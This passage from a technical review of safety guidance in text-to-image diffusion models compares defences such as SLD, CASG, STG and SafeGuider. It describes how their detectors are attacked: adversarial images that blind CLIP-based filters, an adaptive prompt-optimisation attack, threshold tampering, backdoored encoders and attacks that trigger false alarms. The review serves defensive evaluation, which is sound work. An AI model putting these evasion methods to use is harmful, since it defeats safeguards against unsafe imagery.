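With SLD, it finds the category whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's and applies only that category's keywords. With SAFREE, it chooses the category whose subspace contains most of the prompt's embedding. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues similarly found, using their harm density, that acting on the most likely concept worked better than averaging several.

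The next table gives harmful rates on four sets of prompts.

| Safeguard | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% |
| SLD | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% |

With SLD, the quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed. Having GPT-4o choose the category from the prompt before sampling was less reliable. Its harmful rate nearly matched CASG's on T2VSafetyBench, at 12.3%, but was 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, worse than SLD alone. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous prompts and to GPT-4o's choice staying fixed while the picture develops.

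CASG's largest gain, 15.4 percentage points on T2VSafetyBench, partly reflects a poor choice of keywords. Replacing SLD's standard keywords with synonyms lowered its harmful rate on that benchmark from 25.2% to 14.8% without CASG, and adding CASG then lowered it only to 10.6%. CASG also needs a separate prediction for each of the seven categories at every step, while SLD needs one for the whole list. If a picture is both violent and sexual, CASG can correct only one of the two at each step, though it may switch between them from one step to the next.

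## What happens when the safety function is itself the target?

Na and colleagues warn that attackers could target or manipulate the networks that Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) relies on, such as NudeNet and CLIP. They recommend tighter control over access to both the networks and the guidance itself, but they tested neither an attack on STG's safety function nor any form of access control.

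Their warning covers several problems. A detector can misread an image or have no category for the harm it shows. Someone can replace the detector, alter its settings or switch it off. Guidance can also raise the safety score without making the image safer. The evidence is much stronger for some of these problems than for others.

### Misread images

Small alterations can make an image detector miss an unsafe picture. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked a detector that LAION, a publisher of image datasets, used to filter about 176 million pictures out of its largest collection. The detector is a small classifier on top of a public CLIP encoder. It recognised 99.6% of unsafe pictures when they were unaltered, 28.2% when the attacker knew only the encoder and moved the pictures' embeddings towards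 those of harmless ones, and none when the attacker knew the whole detector.

In that experiment, the attacker could change the pixels directly. Someone attacking a safety function inside the sampling loop usually controls only the prompt or a reference image, which makes the attack harder, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about safety functions. However, classifiers may be easier to fool with generated images. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *UnsafeBench* that most of the classifiers they tested were more vulnerable to adversarial changes in AI-generated images than in real ones. NudeNet was among the most vulnerable.

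### An attack designed against SafeGuider

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested its safeguard against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The safeguard scores the prompt's embedding rather than the picture, so it is closely related to a safety function.

CLIP's text encoder adds a marker at the end of every prompt. The marker's vector draws on all the words before it and works as a summary of the prompt. SafeGuider's recogniser is a three-layer network that turns the vector's 768 numbers into a safety score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or lower, SafeGuider looks for a subset of the prompt's words that scores as safe but keeps a similar meaning, and generates the picture from those words.

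On a set of adversarial prompts called P4D, attacks succeeded 87.22% of the time against Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.46% of the time once SafeGuider was added. For the adaptive attack, the attacker searched for prompts that minimise

L = (1 − δ) · L_generate + δ · L_evade

L_generate is low when the prompt leads the generator towards forbidden content, L_evade is low when the recogniser judges the prompt safe, and δ sets the balance between the two. An attempt succeeded only if the prompt got past the recogniser and NudeNet then found nudity in the picture.

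Evading the recogniser conflicts with generating forbidden content because the recogniser and the denoiser both depend on the same encoding of the prompt. The denoiser needs an embedding that carries the forbidden meaning, which the recogniser has learned to detect. When the attacker optimised only for evasion, 7.34% of the prompts got past the recogniser, but only 13.33% of those produced nudity, for an overall success rate of 0.98%. The best compromise between the two aims succeeded 1.84% of the time.

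This test is more demanding than those STG or SAFREE faced, but still narrow. It used one optimised attack, one prompt set and one old generator, with NudeNet as the judge. The published percentages fit a set of 218 prompts. If so, 1.84% is four prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 4.6%.

A low success rate can also mean that the attacker's search was weak. Croce and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their attack always succeeded when allowed larger changes, and that a longer search hardly helped. Qi and colleagues describe no comparable checks. *AEGIS* (2026), a later defence that adjusts the denoiser's attention layers, also withstood an adaptive attack, but its developers designed that attack too.

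The aims may no longer conflict if the attacker controls more than the prompt. Qi and colleagues found that editing the embeddings directly could get past the recogniser, but they set this attack aside because no typed prompt could produce the edited embeddings. A poisoned text encoder would not have that restriction.

### Harm that lies in an image's use

Direct evidence shows that detectors miss whole kinds of harm even when nobody attacks them. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies images that are harmful because of what people can do with them. A cheerful cartoon poster can give dangerous advice about medicines, and a forged record can support a fraud, though neither shows anything shocking.

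The team sent 669 requests for such images to 11 generators, including the recent GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. On average, the generators refused 2.45% of them. The team then tested detectors on 500 of the resulting images, which human reviewers had confirmed as harmful, and on 200 harmless images of the same kinds.

| Check | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0% |
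| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate questions about use | 90.8% | 0% |

Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful images when it received the prompt along with the image. This suggests that an image's purpose is often unclear from the image alone, which is a problem for safety functions like STG's that receive only the image.

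The most successful check covers five harmful uses, such as helping someone carry out a dangerous act or fabricating evidence. For each use, it tests whether the image has relevant content, whether the harm is substantial, and whether the visual presentation supports it. It also tests for context that makes the image harmless. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, the check raised the share caught from 49.8% to 80.4%.

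These figures may overstate the method's performance. Its five categories are the ones the team used to design the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 also helped write the requests. Although the method raised no false alarms on 200 harmless images, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1.5%.

Such a check would be difficult to use for steering generation, because much of the harm lies in text and layout, which are blurred in early denoised estimates. It is probably better suited to finished images.

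Detectors also perform unevenly on the more familiar harms. In *UnsafeBench*, their average F1 score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm.

### Replacing, altering or disabling the detector

There appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker tampers with the safety function of a diffusion generator. The concern is mainly theoretical, but evidence from similar modules supports it. Researchers have made backdoored text encoders and LoRAs that look normal in ordinary tests, and a backdoored detector could look normal too. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues point out that an expert user might switch their guidance off. They suggest fine-tuning the denoiser to follow the corrected path by itself, which would leave no separate safeguard to disable.

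STG's published settings show that even a small alteration could be harmful. In tests with violent prompts, a 0.04 increase in the threshold at which STG corrects a picture lowered the share of pictures judged safe from 70% to 28% on FLUX.1 and from 77% to 25% on Stable Diffusion XL.

Na and colleagues raised the safeguard's threshold while tuning their method, but an insider could make the same change as an attack. Routine checks of image quality would not reveal it. On FLUX.1, the higher threshold slightly improved FID, from 57.77 to 56.59, because the safeguard interfered with fewer pictures.

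### A better score without a safer image

Most of the evidence that guidance can satisfy a safety function without making the picture safer comes from similar systems, the classifiers and reward models discussed earlier. For example, Croce and colleagues changed a plain grey image until its CLIP embedding was close to that of a real picture. The result was meaningless noise with ordinary CLIP, but it resembled the real picture when they used a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial examples.

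STG's CLIP-based safety function for violence could have the same weakness. However, the denoiser makes it unlikely that the output is pure noise, and separate detectors largely confirmed STG's results.

The closest direct evidence comes from Carvajal Reyes and colleagues, who used one version of their method to steer Stable Diffusion away from the concepts listed in its own safety filter. The share of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity fell from 15.9% to 6.6%, but the share that Q16 flagged as inappropriate rose from 30.8% to 35.9%. The guidance therefore reduced nudity without clearly making the pictures safer overall. The researchers suggest that the listed concepts cover only sexual content, and that poorer image quality may have made some pictures more disturbing. Some of the extra flags may also be false alarms.

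### Separate detectors for steering and for the final check

A second detector for the final check could catch images that exploit flaws in the detector that steers generation, but it would help less if both made the same mistakes.

Suppose that each detector misses 10% of unsafe pictures. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses are perfectly correlated, both miss the same 10%, and the second detector adds nothing. In general, if each has a miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

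m² + r · m(1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this is 5.5%, so half of the second detector's benefit is gone.

Two detectors built on the same frozen encoder f are likely to miss many of the same unsafe images. For an image x, they compute a(f(x)) and b(f(x)), where a and b are small classifiers. If an altered unsafe image has the same embedding as a harmless one, neither classifier can tell the two images apart, even if different teams trained the classifiers on different data.

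This is a practical concern because Qu and colleagues found that four of five widely used image safety classifiers were built on CLIP: Q16, MHSC, Stable Diffusion's own filter and NSFW_Detector. NudeNet was the exception. *SP-Guard* (2025) averages four classifiers to get a balanced estimate of harm, but three of them are among these CLIP-based classifiers.

An attack that fools one version of CLIP may not fool another. Croce and colleagues combined LAION's detector with one that used a different, adversarially trained CLIP encoder. Under attack, the two detectors caught 28.2% and 82.8% of unsafe pictures on their own, and the combination caught 91.0%. If their misses had been independent, the combination would have caught 87.7%. In the IP-Adapter experiments, images altered to attack one CLIP encoder also worked much less well on another.

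The combination had a high cost, though. When the attacker altered safe pictures to look unsafe, it accepted only 9.3% of them.

Two detectors with different encoders can still both miss a harm that neither covers. NudeNet and a CLIP-based violence detector, for example, would probably both pass a forged medical certificate. A provider may therefore gain more by combining different kinds of safeguard. *DiSCO* (2026), a method that rewrites prompts to be safer, improved safety against every attack in its tests, including on systems that already had another defence.

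### Adversarially trained detectors

The hardened detector in Croce and colleagues' experiment uses FARE, the training method that also protected IP-Adapter. The detector compares a picture's embedding with those of a small collection of labelled pictures and assigns it the label of the closest one. It caught 98.4% of ordinary unsafe pictures, nearly as many as LAION's detector, and kept most of that accuracy under attack. However, it also wrongly flagged 7.8% of ordinary safe pictures, compared with 1.8% for LAION's.

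The attacker in this test knew the encoder but not the labelled collection, so 82.8% may overestimate the detector's accuracy against someone who knows both. The grey-image experiment suggests that the detector's gradient would be more useful than ordinary CLIP's, which makes it a promising safety function. However, the researchers didn't use it to steer a generator, so it still needs to be tested in the sampling loop.

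In *SC-Pro*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that leaves the detector unchanged. They found that attacks on safety checkers often stop working after a small change to the prompt or the starting noise, so their method also examines nearby variations of each request. An attacker who knew this could look for attacks that survive such changes, just as attackers adapted to the randomness of DiffPure.

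### Restricting access to scores and gradients

Hiding a detector's weights protects it only partly if its encoder is public. In the attack on LAION's detector, keeping the final classifier secret raised the share of unsafe pictures caught from 0% to 28.2%, still far below the normal 99.6%. Na and colleagues' recommendation comes too late for the modules they used, NudeNet and CLIP, because anyone can already download them. A provider could train a private detector and never reveal its scores, but users would still learn something from each refusal or altered picture.

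Steering makes it harder to keep the detector secret, because the program that runs the sampling loop needs the detector's gradient. If a regulator supplied its own classifier, as Carvajal Reyes and colleagues suggest, it would have to share the gradient with the generator's operator, and the gradient is also what an attacker would find most useful. A hosted service can keep the gradient on its own servers, but a user who runs the generator at home has both the detector and its gradient, and can turn the detector off.

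Access controls are more promising against tampering. A provider can limit who may change the detector's weights and thresholds, log every change, and use digital signatures to check that the installed file is the approved one. These ordinary security measures would guard against the insider who raises a threshold, but not against a backdoor already in the approved detector.

### What to do when a module fails

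If NudeNet failed and the program recorded an unsafe score of zero, STG would treat the picture as harmless and continue generating without protection. A safe default would withhold the picture until the detector confirms that it ran. The service could also send the detector test pictures at intervals and stop generating if it misclassified them. No published work appears to have tested such a default in a diffusion generator.

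Checks that catch a crashed or missing detector, and perhaps one with altered settings, would miss a detector that an attacker has fooled, because it still returns a normal-looking score. Refusing whenever a detector raises an alarm also gives attackers a way to disrupt the service. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested attacks that make safety models flag harmless images. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged none of the original images, but after an existing attack method altered them, it flagged 64% to 69% when they accompanied realistic user requests. Someone who spread such images online could cause a service to refuse innocent users.

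A provider could instead fall back on a safer version of the request, as SafeGuider does. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this fallback added about 12 seconds to a 65-second generation time. It removed between 82% and 93% of the nudity that NudeNet had detected without the safeguard, so the resulting picture would still need a working final check.
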